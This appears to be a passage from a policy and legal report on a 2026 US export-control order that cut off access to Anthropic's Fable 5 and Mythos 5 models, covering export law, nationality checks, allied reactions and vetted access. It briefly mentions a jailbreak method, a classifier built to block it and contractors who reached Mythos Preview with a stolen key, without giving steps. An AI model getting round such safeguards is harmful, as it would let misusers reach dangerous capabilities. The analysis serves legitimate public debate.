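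Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account, and the researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a government assessment had found Fable 5's safeguards too weak for the model to be sold.

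### The new classifier

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. When it does, Fable 5 users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more.

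Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and promised the government earlier access to new models and safeguards. These measures apply to users everywhere, and the filter Anthropic introduced in response to the order on foreign access applies regardless of nationality.

### Whether using a model is an export

Companies normally learn from public lists which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency, can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation would need, and Kessler said it doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS has mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese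 customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

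Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For a French engineer using Fable 5 in Boston on a work visa, that country is France. Anthropic would need a licence for the engineer's use only if the model counts as "technology", a reply "releases" it, and Commerce has power over exports to France.

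The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. A model's weights fit that definition best, and the Biden administration's short-lived 2025 rule tried to control them. But the engineer never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter also didn't name any item that Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

Release is harder for the government to show. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill hadn't become law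 by June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already has.

The government's best answer is probably distillation. If a customer can rebuild much of a model by asking it enough questions, then giving them access comes close to handing the model over, and Anthropic itself has warned strongly about this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. So the possibility of reconstruction alone hasn't counted as a release before. The distillation argument also doesn't fit the engineer in Boston well, since they would need thousands of accounts to copy anything.

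| What Commerce could call the export | Whom a licence rule would then cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working exploits | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter covered whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had published opinions pointing the other way |

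Rozenshtein thinks the middle theory is arguable, because a working exploit may be the sort of information the rules define as technology. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block answers containing such exploits, so the dispute over the jailbreak matters legally as well as technically.

The military-intelligence rule also doesn't list France, so Commerce would have to argue that access sold to a French customer might end up with a Chinese or Russian agency. Transfer stations make that quite believable, but they can just as easily use an American's account, which the order didn't cover.

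No court seems to have ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American firm that makes litigation software and employs developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (Legion LegalTech v. United States). It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and every other statute that might support it, and that a step this large needs clear authority from Congress. According to Rasser, the Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which left little for a judge to stop, although Legion could point out that he kept the power to reimpose them. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

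### Why nationality was so hard to check

The order was legally narrower than the phrase "foreign nationals" suggests. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5. It seems the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group could have too, provided its foreign staff did not use the model, although Anthropic's own ownership rule would bar that company.

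To comply, Anthropic would have needed each user's nationality and immigration status, and it had neither. Its identity checks covered only some users and accepted driver's licences. Business customers were a bigger problem. When an American firm's software sends Fable 5 a request, Anthropic sees the firm's account, whether the person behind the request is an employee from Ohio, a developer in Toronto or a customer on holiday from Mexico. Anthropic would have had to rely on the firm to check its staff and customers, and on American employees not to pass answers to Canadian colleagues.

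Developers may now start to build ways to check users' nationality. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The firm presumes that the order was the reason. Lawyers have begun telling other companies to consider how they would check the nationality of people who use AI at work, for example in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If developers build such checks, the next order of this kind could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. It would then hurt fewer people and probably meet less resistance in Washington.

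### Lost work and angry allies

Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Legion told the court that it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its development, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. That claim is somewhat overstated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Legion still had Opus 4.8 and every other Claude model. Legion argued more convincingly that small firms in a fast-moving market fall behind whenever competitors have tools they lack, though here its competitors had lost the model too.

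Security researchers had a stronger complaint, that the ban was holding up legitimate defensive work. By the following Monday, dozens of them had signed an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable", and more than 100 eventually raised this objection, according to Baran. Many would have been looking for flaws in software that Americans use. The ban also hurt the cyber capabilities of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

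The order drew strong criticism in Europe. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be cut off overnight, and Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a kill switch. Jordan Bardella, on the French far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, talked of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

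Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the charge that the order was aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody, including Americans, and turned to export controls only when that failed. Export law distinguishes foreign persons from Americans, and he thinks this is why the order did too. He found no alternative that would have worked as fast. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for ordering production, and no agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration deals with medicines.

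That explains the wording quite well, but it doesn't make nationality a sensible filter, as Christakis himself says. Under the order, a French engineer defending a hospital could no longer legally use the model, while an American criminal still could. A former US official told the New York Times that it was "absurd" to bar Canadians from a model inside the United States while allowing sales of advanced chips to China.

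Other developers took note of the order. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step. Compliance Week described the arrangement as "voluntary in name". Kessler told Congress that companies that ignore the June executive order now know BIS has "tools at our disposal", so a scheme meant to be optional now carries a penalty.

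### Misuse during the eighteen days

Nobody seems to have published evidence that misuse rose or fell while the models were offline. The government gave no public example of a foreign intelligence service using Fable 5, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to harm. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that if the intelligence agencies had such evidence, they should have released some of it.

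The shutdown would be hard to study even with good data, because every country lost Fable 5 on the same evening in June 2026, after only three days of use. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, researchers could compare it with France and Austria, which kept access. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched the traffic from 9 to 12 June for the Amazon method. It could also publish the rate of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 before, during and after the shutdown. A rise during the shutdown would suggest that misusers had switched to Opus 4.8.

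In the small model from the beginning of this report, a total shutdown leaves no evaders, because nobody can reach Fable or Mythos through a VPN or a borrowed account. The remaining misuse is s·r, the share of misusers who switch to a substitute times the substitute's usefulness. If Anthropic's comparison is right, r was close to 1 for the tasks in the Amazon report, so the shutdown could stop only people who gave up instead of switching. For a hacking task that only a Mythos-class model can do, r would be close to 0 and the shutdown would prevent nearly all misuse, but a misuser would first have needed a much better jailbreak than the one the government had heard about.

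The loss to defenders is just as unmeasured, and it fell on people who had been using the models openly.

### Whether such controls help China

*Fable of the Mythos Saga*, a July essay from the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, argued that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it in their warnings about relying on American or Chinese models. Rasser, who works at the think tank SCSP, says Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so each unpredictable pause in access to American models gives developers and governments a reason to try them, and those that switch may not come back.

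There is some historical support for this. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, lists technologies where strict American rules pushed buyers elsewhere or encouraged rivals, including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski add satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal but could still deny the service, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance.

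Galileo was European, though, and in June European politicians talked about Mistral and sovereignty, not Qwen or Kimi. Rivals in allied countries may gain more than China does. Chinese supply isn't obviously safer, either. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering restricting its own best models, according to Jamison's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026). Its draft rules followed in October.

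It also matters who the customer is. Suppose a firm gains g dollars a day by using an American model instead of the best alternative, and that a sudden 18-day cut-off costs it D dollars in broken work. If it expects q such cut-offs a year, staying is worthwhile as long as

g × (365 − 18q) > q × D

In a hypothetical case where a firm gains $100 a day by staying and each cut-off costs it $20,000, it should stay unless it expects more than about 1.7 cut-offs a year. A hospital network or ministry with the same daily gain but a cost of $500,000 per cut-off should leave if it expects more than about one every 14 years. One episode is unlikely to drive away ordinary companies, but it could well persuade a government to pay for a second supplier, and governments complained most.

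Several of the order's critics still want the US government to have the power to stop a release. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards. Rasser proposes an independent agency that would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written finding. If it published no finding by then, the restriction would lapse. The agency could respond to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and closer monitoring, and reserve shutdowns for acute threats.

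Rasser's critics worry that the industry would capture such an agency, or that whoever is in power would politicise it. He answers that the present system already has this weakness, since a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He is right about the process, although the competitor, Amazon, has a stake in Anthropic, which makes sabotage an unlikely motive. Funding is a harder problem, because CAISI has about 30 staff and has had roughly $30 million since 2024, and a 72-hour review is worth little if nobody competent is free to do it.

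Rules like these would answer most of the Peterson Institute's objection to ad hoc controls. A customer in Warsaw can plan around a law with deadlines and published reasons, but not around a private letter sent on a Friday evening. Reinsch, who is more pessimistic, thinks that strict and lax controls both fail, that no technical fix is permanent, and that the United States should concentrate on advancing its own technology faster.

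### Choosing users one by one

The main alternative to sorting people by country is vetted access, in which the developer or the government approves particular organisations for a dangerous model and refuses everyone else. Anthropic had done this with Mythos since April, when about 150 companies and government bodies had access, according to AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. The June exemption worked similarly, but Commerce approved the list.

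| Person | Letter of 12 June | Mythos 5 after 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| American engineer at a US bank | allowed in law, but lost access in the shutdown | allowed if the bank is on the list |
| French engineer at the same bank | barred | allowed if the bank is on the list |
| French engineer at a hospital in Lyon | barred | barred, since the first list was of US organisations |
| American criminal | allowed in law, but lost access in the shutdown | no access |

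The exemption handled the first and last rows better than the original order, and it stopped treating foreign employees of approved firms as a threat. It relied on employers, who know their staff far better than Anthropic can know an account holder. But access still depended on country in one important respect, because the hospital in Lyon couldn't get on the list however careful it was.

Developers and governments may also disagree about which foreign partners to trust. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reportedly also alarmed US officials, although South Korea is an American ally. A developer may judge a foreign partner mostly by its security team, while an official may consider who else can get into its network. Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published its criteria.

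Vetting also doesn't keep out every unapproved user, since the contractors who reached Mythos Preview with a stolen key were never on any list. Vetting suits a model that a few hundred organisations need. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people use the service on which it sold Fable 5, and nobody can interview them all, so preventing misuse of a model like that has to depend mostly on safeguards and monitoring.

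Small defenders lose out as well. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably doesn't have staff to apply for a place on a government list, as a large bank does, although attackers may be just as interested in her code. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including those abroad.
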